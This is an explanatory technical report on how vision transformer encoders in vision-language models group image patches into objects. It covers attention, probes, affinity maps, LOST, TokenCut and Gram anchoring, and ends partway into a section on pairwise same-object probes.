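# How visual encoders in vision-language models group image regions into objects and scenes

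## What a visual encoder does, and what grouping means

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and operate software from screenshots. Most have two main parts, a visual encoder and a language model. The encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), and the language model generates an answer from those vectors and the user's question. The encoder is usually a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into a grid of small square patches and represents each patch by a vector.

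Nothing in that grid marks where one object stops and the next begins. A car may cover two hundred patches, and some of them also cover part of the wall behind it. A model can't reliably answer "how many cars are there?" unless something in it represents which patches go together. Psychologists have studied the corresponding problem in human vision, called perceptual organisation, for about a century. Since 2021, when the first DINO model turned out to separate objects from their backgrounds without any labels, researchers have looked for the same kind of organisation inside vision transformers.

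### From the image to the language model

Muse Glimmer, a model whose weights Meta released in October 2026, has a visual encoder that divides images into patches of 14 × 14 pixels (Muse Glimmer team, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, 2026). A photograph of two red cars parked in front of a white house, 448 pixels on each side, becomes a grid of 32 × 32, or 1,024, patches. Each patch holds 588 numbers, three colour values for each of its 196 pixels. The standard method, described in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), is to unroll those numbers into one vector and multiply it by a learned matrix. This produces the patch embedding, the vector that represents the patch from then on. In Muse Glimmer's encoder, it is 1,536 numbers long.

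At this stage a patch of red paint has the same embedding wherever it lies in the picture, so the encoder needs position information. The standard method is to add a vector to each embedding that depends on the patch's place in the grid. The encoders in Google's Gemma 4 models do this and also use each patch's row and column when comparing patches (Gemma Team, 2026, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*). Many encoders also add a vector that belongs to no patch, called the [CLS] token (short for "class"). It starts out the same for every image, picks up information from the patches as it passes through the network, and ends as a summary of the whole picture.

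The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (50 in Muse Glimmer's encoder). Each layer has an attention step, in which patches exchange information, and a feed-forward step, which transforms every embedding separately. The output is again 1,024 patch embeddings, one for each place in the grid.

A connector passes the patch vectors to the language model. Muse Glimmer's connector first joins each block of 2 × 2 neighbouring patches into one vector, leaving 256 vectors. A small network then maps each vector to 6,656 numbers, the size the language model uses for words. The language model processes the 256 visual tokens in one sequence with the words of the question.

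The connector can do very little grouping. In the version that *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) writes out in formulas, it maps each patch embedding independently, so it cannot compare the left car with the right one. Muse Glimmer's merging step mixes only four neighbouring patches. If the model's answer reflects which patches make up which car, either the encoder already represented that or the language model, which has its own attention layers, computed it afterwards.

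This arrangement goes back to LLaVA (2023), which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats as the minimal template: a frozen encoder (its weights stay fixed), a language model, and a small connector trained first on captioned images. Later designs vary how the encoder passes information to the language model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that Alibaba's Qwen3-VL sends vectors from several encoder layers to corresponding layers of the language model, which gives information from the encoder's middle layers a direct route. It is unclear how much this helps. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) found that the same method sped up training but did not meaningfully improve test scores, and Qwen3.5 dropped it, according to *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026).

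### Attention, and why grouping depends on relations

In the attention step, each attention head uses three learned matrices to compute three vectors from every patch embedding $x_i$: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The head compares the query of patch $i$ with the keys of all patches, turns the results into weights, and sums the values accordingly:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

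Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1 for each patch $i$. A layer contains several heads, each with its own matrices, and adds their combined output to $x_i$. Suppose that in one head, the query from a patch on the left car's door matches the keys of that car's wheel and bumper. The door's embedding then takes in information from the wheel and bumper, and little from the house.

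Every operation in the encoder except attention handles patches one at a time. Without attention, the embedding of the door patch could depend only on its own 588 numbers and its position, and a square of plain red paint doesn't show which car it belongs to, or whether it belongs to a car at all. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that because the patch is the smallest unit the network represents, any grouping into objects has to come from relations between patches, and attention is the only mechanism that relates them.

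The two cars also show why position matters. Suppose they are the same model in the same light, and one patch on each door has exactly the same pixels. Without position information, the two patches would start with the same embedding. They would then have the same query and key, receive the same weighted sum, and remain identical after every layer, as Li and colleagues prove. The encoder also has to combine position with evidence about which parts of the image are connected, because the patch nearest to the left car's bumper may lie on the right car.

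The score $q_i \cdot k_j$ equals $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, which multiplies entries of one embedding by entries of the other. The architecture's basic operation is therefore comparing pairs of embeddings, so Li and colleagues looked for the same-object signal with a probe of the same mathematical form as this score.

### How encoders learn, and which ones are in use

Ordinary training gives an encoder no information about which patches belong together. The content of its embeddings depends on the task it learns. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) compares 25 encoders and sorts them into four families.

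The DINO models learn by self-distillation, which uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. Each copy receives a different crop or recolouring of the same image, and training adjusts the student until its output matches the teacher's. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. This training uses no labels or captions. Two crops of the photograph will often show different parts of the same car, and Li and colleagues suggest that this favours features that persist across views of an object.

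CLIP is the best-known encoder trained contrastively on images and text. From large batches of images and captions, it learns to place each image's vector close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of the other captions. CLIP's loss applies to a single vector for the whole image, so it trains the patch representations only through their contribution to that vector. SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder belong to the same family.

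In masked image modelling, the encoder receives part of an image and learns to fill in the rest. MAE reconstructs the pixels of the hidden patches, while EVA-02 predicts the features that CLIP would assign to them. This difference may affect grouping, since pixels can be predicted largely from nearby colour and texture. Supervised classification, the oldest of the four, trains the network on labelled images, usually from ImageNet, where each image has one label for its main object.

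The encoders in current vision-language models mostly come from the image-text family, sometimes combined with others. Muse Glimmer uses a frozen Perception Encoder with 1.8 billion parameters, and Qwen3-VL starts from SigLIP 2 and trains it further. The Chinese company Z.ai built a mixed encoder for GLM-5V-Turbo. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (GLM-5V-Turbo Team, 2026) reports that 35 percent of each image was hidden, and the encoder first learned to reconstruct the hidden regions in the feature spaces of both SigLIP 2 and DINOv3. It was then trained contrastively on 8 billion images paired with Chinese or English text.

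Pure self-distillation encoders are rarer inside these models, although they dominate research on grouping. STEP3-VL's developers found that DINOv3 did very well on purely visual tasks but learned slowly once they attached it to a language model. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks pairings of encoders and language models, and one pairing with DINOv2 ViT-L/14 places 151st. It scored 74.4 on a test of whether named objects are present and 8.6 on questions about documents, so the low rank reflects poor text reading more than poor object recognition. Findings about DINOv2 may not apply to the encoder in a typical vision-language model.

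Two recent designs fall outside the four families. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has an encoder, MoonViT-V2, that was trained from scratch together with the language model. According to the model card, *Kimi K3*, the encoder has 401 million parameters, in a model of 2.8 trillion. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no encoder. It cuts the image into larger patches of 48 × 48 pixels, multiplies each by a single matrix, adds the coordinates, and passes the result to the language model, whose layers must do all the grouping.

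Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, compared these designs by training every part from scratch on common data with the same total computation. An encoder trained jointly with the language model did as well as pretrained ones, including a self-supervised one. This does not fit well with STEP3-VL's conclusion that an encoder needs prior alignment with language, though the pretrained encoders kept learning during the joint stage, which may have reduced the differences between encoders. Models without an encoder did worse on visual questions, even with 0.4 billion extra parameters in the language model, and needed about three times the computation to catch up. Brown and colleagues measured general question answering, so we can't tell from their result whether weaker grouping was the cause. They also note that most models still use a pretrained encoder,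 and that Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling model without an encoder but included one with 292 million parameters in Inkling 2 Small.

### Four questions about two red cars

"Grouping" can mean several things, and an encoder may do one but not another. Suppose the left car in the photograph partly hides the right one.

Grouping patches into instances means deciding whether each pair of patches belongs to the same object. In an image of two cars, the left car's door belongs with its wheel but not with the right car's door, however alike the doors look. If a lamp post splits the view of the right car in two, both pieces still belong to that car.

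Grouping patches by class means grouping them by the kind of object they belong to. Both car doors are "car" and the wall is "house". An encoder that had learned only these labels would merge the two cars into one group. Many tests would miss this, because grouping by class and grouping by instance give the same result in a picture with one car and one house. Telling them apart requires a scene with at least two objects of the same kind.

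A viewer also separates figure from ground. Where a car meets the wall, the border gives the car its shape, and the wall appears to continue behind it. A viewer can see this without recognising anything, as a driver must when separating an unknown obstacle from the road. Whether a region is figure or ground depends on the border, since the house is ground to the cars but figure against the sky. The comparison of 25 encoders simplifies this by training its probes on photographs with a single dominant object, where every patch that does not straddle the border counts as either figure or ground.

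The last question is which features go with which object. A picture of two red cars and a white house contains red, white, cars and a house, and so does a picture of two white cars and a red house. A model that stored only this list of features could not tell the pictures apart, and might report a red house in the first. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from this situation and defines binding as the information a representation holds about which combinations of features are present.

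Researchers use "binding" for both the first question and the last. Li and colleagues call it object binding when a network represents which patches lie on one object, but Huang and colleagues write that this leaves open whether the network binds features. Three researchers, Yihao Li, Saeed Salehi and Konrad Kording, worked on both papers. This report calls the first ability patch grouping and the second feature binding. In the example, an encoder might assign every patch to the right car and house, and the language model might still attach "red" to the wrong one.

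### Grouping and binding in human vision

Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, produced the classic demonstrations of how people group what they see. In a 1923 paper, he printed rows of dots in different arrangements. Evenly spaced dots look like a plain row, but when every second gap is wider, the dots look like pairs, and it takes effort to see them any other way. This is grouping by proximity. People also group dots of similar colour or shape (similarity) and elements that move together (common fate). They see crossing lines as two smooth curves passing through each other rather than two bent ones meeting at a point (continuity), and they tend to see an outline with gaps as a complete shape (closure).

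These regularities can conflict. In the photograph, the two cars' similar colour favours joining them, while the smooth outline of the front car favours separating them. The cues are tendencies, and they do not by themselves determine which one takes precedence.

Another group of cues concerns figure and ground. People tend to see a region as figure if it is surrounded by another region, convex (bulging outwards), or symmetrical. Some of these cues reflect statistics of natural scenes, where objects tend to be more convex than the gaps between them. An encoder trained on millions of photographs is exposed to the same statistics, so there is reason to look for these cues in artificial networks too, although the encoder could rely on texture instead.

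Feature binding has a separate history. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond mainly to one kind of feature, such as colour, orientation or motion, so knowing which neurons are active is not enough to tell which colour goes with which shape. Christoph von der Malsburg brought the term "binding" into neuroscience in 1981, borrowing it from computer science, where a program binds a variable to a value.

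Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade had proposed an answer the year before. In their feature integration theory, the visual system registers colours, orientations and other features in parallel across the whole scene, and joins the features at a location when the viewer attends to it. Much of the evidence came from search times. Viewers spot a red letter among green ones immediately, however many green letters there are. When only the combination of colour and shape marks the target, as with a red X among red Os and green Xs, the search takes longer with each letter added.

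If attention joins features, people who cannot attend properly should sometimes join them wrongly. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt tested this in 1982 by flashing rows of coloured letters with a digit at each end and asking participants to report the digits first. Participants often reported letters in the wrong colour, and that colour more often belonged to another letter in the row than was absent from the row. Treisman and Schmidt named these errors illusory conjunctions. Brain damage can cause a lasting form of this problem. In Balint's syndrome, as Li and colleagues summarise it, patients still perceive features but can no longer bind them.

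In Treisman's sense, attention is a limited resource that a person directs at one place after another, whereas a transformer computes attention for all patches at once, using the formula given earlier. Li and colleagues see a real parallel, since both regulate how information from different places combines. But an encoder runs through its layers once, and Li and colleagues note that attention in the brain is thought to be recurrent, with signals returning to earlier stages.

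### What probes and ablations can show

Most evidence about grouping in encoders comes from probes. The figure-ground study offers a simple case. Its researchers ran photographs through a frozen encoder, took the embedding $f$ of each patch at a given layer, and fitted

$$\text{probe}(f) = \sigma(w^\top f + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the patch belongs to the figure. The training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the number $b$. If the probe then does well on new photographs, the embeddings contain information about figure and ground in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

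A probe could score fairly well from position alone, because photographers tend to put their subject near the middle. The researchers therefore measured how accurate a guess based only on a patch's location would be. They also fitted the same probes to networks with random weights, to see what the architecture provides without any learning. Probes on trained encoders did much better than both the location guess and the probes on random networks.

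A poor score proves less than one might expect. Huang and colleagues show this with a short derivation. Let $Z$ be the representation and $O$ the list of objects present. The probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy loss $L$, is

$$L = H(O \mid Z) + D \geq H(O \mid Z)$$

The term $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the objects that remains even for an ideal probe of $Z$. The term $D$ is never negative and measures how far the actual probe falls short of the ideal one. A high loss may therefore come from missing information or from a weak probe. Apart from sampling error, a probe can underestimate but not overestimate the information in a representation.

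A stronger probe is the obvious remedy, but a deep network trained on an encoder's embeddings may do the grouping itself. The raw pixels of the photograph already determine which objects are in it, so a large enough network trained on pixels could answer every question about the cars, even though the pixels are not grouped. Success with a simple probe is therefore better evidence that the encoder did the grouping, and studies often report several probes of increasing power for this reason. A probe with its own attention step needs particular care, because it can combine information across patches that the encoder had left separate.

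Even when a simple probe accurately recovers information from the embeddings, that information may be a by-product that no later layer uses. Researchers can test this with ablation, which means removing or scrambling the relevant part of the activity and measuring how the output changes. If removing the same-object signal makes the model worse at counting cars, and removing a random part of equal size does not, then counting probably depends on that signal. This inference is weaker if the removed part also carried other information, such as colour, or if the change produces activity unlike anything the later layers received in training. An ablation that has no effect is also ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

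A further, much cruder check for complete vision-language models is to ask the same questions without the picture, because a language model can guess some answers from the question alone. For example, it can guess that a car is red because cars often are. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* applies this check throughout.

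## Objects in patch similarities and attention maps

A trained probe always leaves some doubt about whether the encoder or the probe did the grouping. To avoid this, researchers can run an image through a frozen encoder and, without training anything, use its attention weights or the similarities between its patch embeddings to check whether patches on the same object stand out together. The results depend heavily on which layer, vectors and similarity threshold they choose.

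### Object outlines in DINO's attention

This work began with *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the first DINO model and examined which patches its [CLS] token attends to in the last layer. An image of a single head's attention weights, with one brightness value per patch, often showed the outline of an object. Different heads highlighted different objects or parts, some of them small or partly hidden.

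To measure this, Caron and colleagues kept the patches that together received 60 percent of the attention and compared this mask with the annotated object regions in PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the area two regions share by the total area they cover. DINO scored 45.9 percent. A network with the same architecture trained on ImageNet labels scored 27.3 percent, not far above the random baseline of 22.0 percent.

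Other kinds of training without labels have a similar effect. *Teaching Matters* (2022) reports the same measurement at every layer of several encoders, on a different set of images. MAE and a similar encoder, BEiT, produced masks about as good as DINO's. The late layers of CLIP and of encoders trained on class labels produced much worse masks, though the gap was smaller in the early and middle layers. Part of CLIP's poor result came from using only the [CLS] token's attention, since averaging the attention of all patches instead greatly improved the masks from its final layer.

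Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* why the [CLS] token is a poor guide to where objects are, even in DINO. It is trained to summarize the whole image, so it also picks up texture and context from outside the object, and its attention maps contain stray bright spots or miss parts of objects. They argue that the relations between patches show the grouping more directly.

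### Affinity maps and the Gram matrix

The usual measure of how alike two patch embeddings are is their cosine similarity:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two patch vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. An affinity map shows the similarity between one chosen patch and every other patch in the image. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that in DINOv3, the patches most similar to the chosen one tend to lie on the same object.

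The Gram matrix contains all the affinity maps of an image, with the map of patch $i$ in row $i$. If the rows of $X$ are the embeddings, each scaled to length 1, the matrix is $G = XX^\top$. For the photograph of 1,024 patches in the previous section, it has just over a million entries. The similarities are symmetric, unlike the attention weights, which are computed from one patch's query and another's key.

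A small example shows how objects appear in this table. Take six patches from a photograph of one car in front of a house. Two are on the car (door and bumper) and four are on the house (the wall right beside the bumper, a window, another piece of wall and the roof). Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, so that it can be drawn as an arrow of length 1, and that the arrows point at 0°, 40°, 115°, 140°, 150° and 160°. Each similarity is then the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

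| | Door | Bumper | Wall by bumper | Window | Wall | Roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Door** | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.42 | −0.77 | −0.87 | −0.94 |
| **Bumper** | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.26 | −0.17 | −0.34 | −0.50 |
| **Wall by bumper** | −0.42 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| **Window** | −0.77 | −0.17 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| **Wall** | −0.87 | −0.34 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| **Roof** | −0.94 | −0.50 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

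The car and the house form two blocks of high values. The value of 0.26 between the bumper and the wall beside it makes the border between the blocks less clear, which can happen when a patch covers a little of both objects.

### Cutting the patches into two groups

Two methods use such a table to find an object. Both treat the patches as points in a network and link similar ones. *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels* (Siméoni, Puy and colleagues, 2021) introduced the earlier method, LOST, which links two patches if their similarity is zero or more. Including each patch's link to itself, the door in the example has two links, the bumper three, the wall by the bumper five and the other house patches four each.

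LOST assumes that an object covers less of the image than the background does, so the patch with the fewest links probably lies on an object. This patch becomes the seed, which here is the door. LOST then looks at other patches with few links (typically the 100 lowest in a real image) and adds those similar to the seed. If we consider only the two lowest here, LOST adds the bumper. Finally, it sums each patch's similarity to the seeds and keeps the patch if the total is not negative. The wall by the bumper is linked to the bumper, with a similarity of 0.26, but its similarity to the door is −0.42, so the total is −0.16 and LOST drops it. In a real image, LOST keeps the connected region around the first seed and draws a box around it.

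TokenCut, from Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, considers all the links at once. It gives a link weight 1 if the similarity is at least 0.2 and a tiny weight otherwise, which produces the same links in our example. It then looks for the split into groups $A$ and $B$ that minimises

$$\text{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{C(A,B)}{C(A,V)} + \frac{C(A,B)}{C(B,V)}$$

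where $C(A,B)$ is the total weight of the links between the groups, and $C(A,V)$ is the total weight of the links from $A$ to all patches, including its own. Separating the car from the house cuts one link. The car patches have 5 links in total and the house patches 17, so the score is 1/5 + 1/17, or about 0.26. Splitting off the door alone also cuts just one link, but scores 1/2 + 1/20 = 0.55, because the formula penalises very small groups. Moving the wall by the bumper over to the car's side cuts three links and also scores 0.55.

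No computer can try every split of 1,024 patches, so TokenCut solves an easier problem in which each patch receives a number instead of a side. With $E$ as the table of link weights and $D$ as the diagonal matrix of each patch's total, it solves

$$(D - E)\,y = \lambda D\,y$$

and takes the solution with the second-smallest $\lambda$. (The smallest gives every patch the same number.) For the six patches, this solution is approximately 1.00, 0.63, −0.08, −0.29, −0.29 and −0.29. TokenCut splits the patches at the average, 0.11, which puts the door and bumper on one side. It takes the side with the number furthest from zero as the foreground, and here that is the car.

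LOST and TokenCut both locate objects better than the [CLS] attention map does. The standard score, CorLoc, is the percentage of images in which the predicted box and a real object's box share more than half of the total area they cover together. On PASCAL VOC 2007, with the same small DINO encoder, thresholding the [CLS] attention scored 45.8 percent, LOST 61.9 percent and TokenCut 68.8 percent.

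These scores provide little evidence about whether DINO distinguishes instances of the same class. If a second car of the same model and colour partly hid the first, both methods would tend to put the two in one region. Wang and colleagues report that TokenCut misses one of the objects when several overlap, and that neither method can handle occlusion. CorLoc also requires only one correct box per image. The results show that DINO's patch similarities separate a prominent object from its background, which an encoder could do with class information alone. Trained pairwise probes are better suited to testing whether DINO also distinguishes one car from the other.

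### CLIP and the role of pooling

Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, found a more serious problem in CLIP. They compared each patch embedding with the vectors of class names to find which name matched. In a photograph of a bird, "bird" matched every patch, including those in the background.

CLIPpy, Ranasinghe and colleagues' modified model, differs from the original mainly in two ways. Its image encoder starts from DINO's weights instead of random ones, and it forms the image vector by max pooling, which takes the largest value that any patch has in each dimension, instead of using a [CLS] token. Each dimension of the image vector then depends on a single patch, so training adjusts that patch instead of spreading the adjustment over the whole image. Ranasinghe and colleagues suggest that, over many images of birds in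 different places, the easiest way to match the word "bird" is to use the patches on the bird.

"Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models" compares CLIP and CLIPpy, both trained on the same 134 million image-text pairs. It clusters the patch embeddings of each VOC image into eight groups, without using any text, and compares the groups with the annotated regions. CLIPpy reached a Jaccard similarity of 54.6 percent, compared with 38.9 percent for CLIP.

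Further tests with 12 million pairs separate the effects of pooling and pretraining. When training still started from DINO's weights but a [CLS] token replaced max pooling, the Jaccard similarity fell from 47.5 to 40.4, and the score for naming the class at each location fell from 50.8 to 4.0. So [CLS] training weakens the match between patches and words more than it weakens the grouping itself. Pretraining also mattered, since the Jaccard similarity was only 43.6 when training started from random weights and 43.3 when it started from weights trained on ImageNet labels, compared with 47.5 for DINO's weights. But DINO's weights were not sufficient on their own, because freezing them cut the naming score to 10.4.

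Better localisation also made CLIPpy less dependent on backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy at recognising waterbirds fell from 80.2 percent on water backgrounds to 48.1 percent on land backgrounds, while CLIPpy's fell only from 76.9 to 74.9 percent.

### Why the maps can mislead

Some patch embeddings do not describe their part of the image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that both supervised and self-supervised encoders produce a few patch embeddings with unusually large norms, or lengths, mostly in background areas with little information. The network reuses these patches for internal computation. On an attention map, such a patch can make a spot of empty sky look like an important object. As a working definition, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the 2 percent of patches with the largest norms as outliers.

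Darcet and colleagues solved the problem by adding a few extra input tokens, called registers. Like the [CLS] token, registers don't belong to any patch, and the network can use them for this internal work. Encoders trained with registers produced smoother maps, and object-discovery methods began to work on larger models. Retraining may not be necessary. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes adding a register to an already trained DINOv2 model at test time, which cleaned up the maps that LOST computes and improved LOST's results.

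Even a clean attention map shows only similarity between patches. Paria Mehrani and John Tsotsos argued in 2023 that self-attention in vision transformers groups things by the similarity of their features, and that this differs from attention in the psychological sense. The attention formula makes their point plausible, because two patches with similar embeddings have similar queries and keys, so they attend to and receive attention from the same places. This grouping resembles the Gestalt cue of similarity and has the same weakness, since a white van in front of a white house would tend to merge with the wall.

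How serious this problem is depends on the features. In the first layer, similar features mostly mean similar colour and texture. By the last layer, each embedding also contains information from the patch's surroundings, so a tyre and a windscreen can have similar embeddings because both are parts of a car. Feature similarity could in principle separate two identical cars, if the embeddings contained enough information about which car each patch belongs to. The argument is a good reason not to read an affinity map as a map of objects, but it doesn't rule out that the encoder groups patches by object.

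The choice of test can reverse the ranking of models. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, took 1,020 affinity maps, each for one chosen point in a photograph. They gradually lowered the brightness threshold and recorded how much of the object and how much of the rest of the image passed it. DINOv2 did best, followed by MAE and then the original DINO. With TokenCut, the original DINO beats DINOv2, as the DINOv3 results below show, possibly because a few stray patches can shift a cut through the whole image but barely affect the average affinity map.

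### Object information across heads and layers

LOST and TokenCut originally used only the keys from the last layer. Rawlekar and colleagues (CVPR 2026) tested how much this leaves out. Using 4,000 photographs, they computed three similarity tables for every attention head in every layer, comparing queries with queries, keys with keys and values with values, and averaged the three. They sorted the heads into five clusters by how alike their tables were, and called the cluster with the most last-layer heads the object cluster.

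Four of the twelve heads in the last layer (layer 11) often fell outside the object cluster. Two of them missed parts of a man in one example, and the other two included much of the background. Many heads from layers 8 to 10 belonged to the object cluster. Its high concentration in the last layer is partly a product of the method, which picks the cluster most concentrated there.

The TokenCut results are better evidence because they do not depend on how the researchers labelled the cluster. On VOC 2007, the standard version scored 26.0 with DINOv3. Using only the selected last-layer heads raised this to 27.5, and adding the selected heads from earlier layers raised it to 30.8, so most of the gain came from layers that the standard method ignores. With DINOv2, the full method raised the score from 16.2 to 25.7. These scores are far below those in other studies because the set-ups differ, so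 only the gains are informative.

Keys, values and queries all contributed. Individually, keys worked best, followed by values and then queries, but the average of all three worked better still. Adeli and colleagues had found that queries worked about as well as keys, and both better than values, so it is unclear whether queries or values work better. The same spread across layers appeared in a larger DINO model and in MAE, although MAE's maps were much noisier.

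Rawlekar and colleagues also used the resulting maps to help vision-language models. They gave LLaVA-1.5 a second input in which DINO's map highlighted the objects, and combined its predictions from this input and the ordinary image. Accuracy on a test of whether particular objects are present rose from 77.4 to 83.6 percent. The extra information came from a separate encoder, so this doesn't show that LLaVA's own encoder lacked it. The researchers note that their method separates foreground from background but does not divide the foreground into individual objects.

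### How DINOv3 preserves patch similarities

Long training can degrade the structure these methods rely on. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) observed this in *DINOv3* while training a 6.7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy at classifying whole images kept improving, but its ability to label individual patches declined after about 200,000 training steps and eventually fell below its early level. Affinity maps were smooth and stayed close to the relevant object at 200,000 steps, but by 600,000 they also highlighted many unrelated patches.

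The cause was that the patch embeddings became more and more similar to the [CLS] token, so each patch in effect described more of the whole image and less of its own location. Stray high-norm patches were not the cause, since the model had registers and its patch norms stayed stable.

The remedy, called Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the model whose patch similarities were still good. For each image, it compares the Gram matrix of the model in training, $X_S X_S^\top$, with that of the earlier version, $X_G X_G^\top$, and adds a penalty for the difference:

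$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\rVert_F^2$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ means the sum of the squared differences over all entries. The penalty constrains only the similarities, so the embeddings can still change. For instance, if training rotated all six arrows in the car example by 30°, the table would stay the same and the penalty would be zero.

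Siméoni and colleagues switched the penalty on after a million training steps, and the damaged similarities recovered within about 10,000 more. They measured the effect on ADE20k, a set of scenes with 150 classes of region, using a linear classifier to label each patch. The score, which is the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes, rose from 50.3 to 53.6. It reached 55.7 when the earlier model used as the reference processed images at twice the resolution, which gives smoother similarities. Accuracy at classifying whole images barely changed, from 88.2 to 88.0 percent. A reference model taken from the millionth step worked poorly because its similarities had already degraded.

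Preserving similarities within an image doesn't preserve all local information. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) compares standard anchoring with a variant that takes its reference from a DINO model. In a base-size encoder, the variant made it much easier to match the same point across views but had mixed effects on how well the embeddings preserved appearance. In a larger encoder, the deep layers preserved appearance better, but matching did not consistently improve. The Gram matrix can also be transferred to other encoders. Adeli and colleagues (2026) found that training supervised models to match a self-supervised model's Gram matrix brought them closer to human grouping.

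### Newer image-text encoders

Siméoni and colleagues compared DINOv3 with SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, the encoders behind Qwen3-VL and Muse Glimmer. They ran TokenCut on the output embeddings of every model, choosing the best similarity threshold for each, and also trained linear classifiers on ADE20k:

| Encoder | Training | TokenCut on VOC 2007 (CorLoc) | Patch labels on ADE20k (average overlap) |
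|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Self-distillation | 66.1 | 55.9 |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation | 55.6 | 49.5 |
| Web-DINO | Self-distillation | 26.1 | 42.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Image-text | 20.5 | 42.7 |
| Perception Encoder, core version | Image-text | 14.2 | 38.9 |
| Perception Encoder, spatial version | Image-text, then imitation of SAM 2 | 51.2 | 49.3 |

The original base-size DINO scored 60.1 with TokenCut, so newer encoders are not always better at this. Self-distillation doesn't guarantee a good result either. Web-DINO has 7 billion parameters and uses DINO-style training but scored only a little above SigLIP 2.

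The two columns also measure different things. SigLIP 2 is 7 points behind DINOv2 when a classifier labels the patches, but 35 points behind with TokenCut. Its patches evidently contain a good deal of information about what they show that plain cosine similarity does not reveal. TokenCut weighs every dimension of the embedding equally, while a trained classifier can ignore those that do not help. The test also used only the final output, and *Teaching Matters* found CLIP's early and middle layers more competitive. A vision-language model may therefore be able to use more information than the TokenCut score suggests, especially one like Qwen3-VL, which also uses the encoder's middle layers.

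Image-text encoders' weak results are harder to excuse in video tracking. Siméoni and colleagues took correct outlines of each object in the first frame and carried them forward using only patch similarity. At the highest resolution on the DAVIS test, DINOv3 scored 83.3, while the image-text encoders SigLIP 2 and the core Perception Encoder scored 62.9 and 49.8. This comes closer to testing whether an encoder distinguishes individual objects, although the method starts with objects that are already separated.

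Developers can improve patch similarities after image-text training. The spatial version of Perception Encoder was trained to imitate SAM 2, a segmentation model trained on annotated object masks, and its TokenCut score is more than three times that of the core version. DINOv3's developers instead added language to an encoder that already had good patch similarities. They froze the encoder, placed two new transformer layers on top, and trained a text encoder to match captions with a combination of the [CLS] token and the average patch embedding. Unlike in CLIP, this training acts directly on the patches' output, and the frozen encoder keeps its original similarities.

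## Decoding whether two patches belong to the same object

If an encoder recorded which car a patch belongs to in only a small part of the embedding, TokenCut's plain similarity could miss it, because similarities in colour, texture and class would outweigh it. A trained probe can learn to pick out that part. Li and colleagues trained probes on pairs of patches, and their best one separated same-object from different-object pairs with 90 percent accuracy. Most of those pairs were easy, though, and later studies have tried to find out how much of the accuracy reflects grouping by instance.

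### Four kinds of probe

Each probe takes the embeddings $x$ and $y$ of two patches at the same layer and returns the probability that both lie on one object. The simplest is linear:

$$P_{\text{linear}} = \sigma(Wx + Wy + b)$$

Here $W$ is a single row of weights, so the probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. No such probe can classify every pair correctly, however the encoder represents objects. Take two patches on the left car, with scores $l_1$ and $l_2$, and two on the right car, with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$. If the probe accepts both same-car pairs, then $l_1 + l_2$ and $r_1 + r_2$ each exceed some threshold $t$, so the four scores add up to more than $2t$. If it also rejects the mixed pairs, then $l_1 + r_1$ and $l_2 + r_2$ are each at most $t$, so the same four scores add up to at most $2t$, which is a contradiction.

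The quadratic probe multiplies the embeddings instead of adding them:

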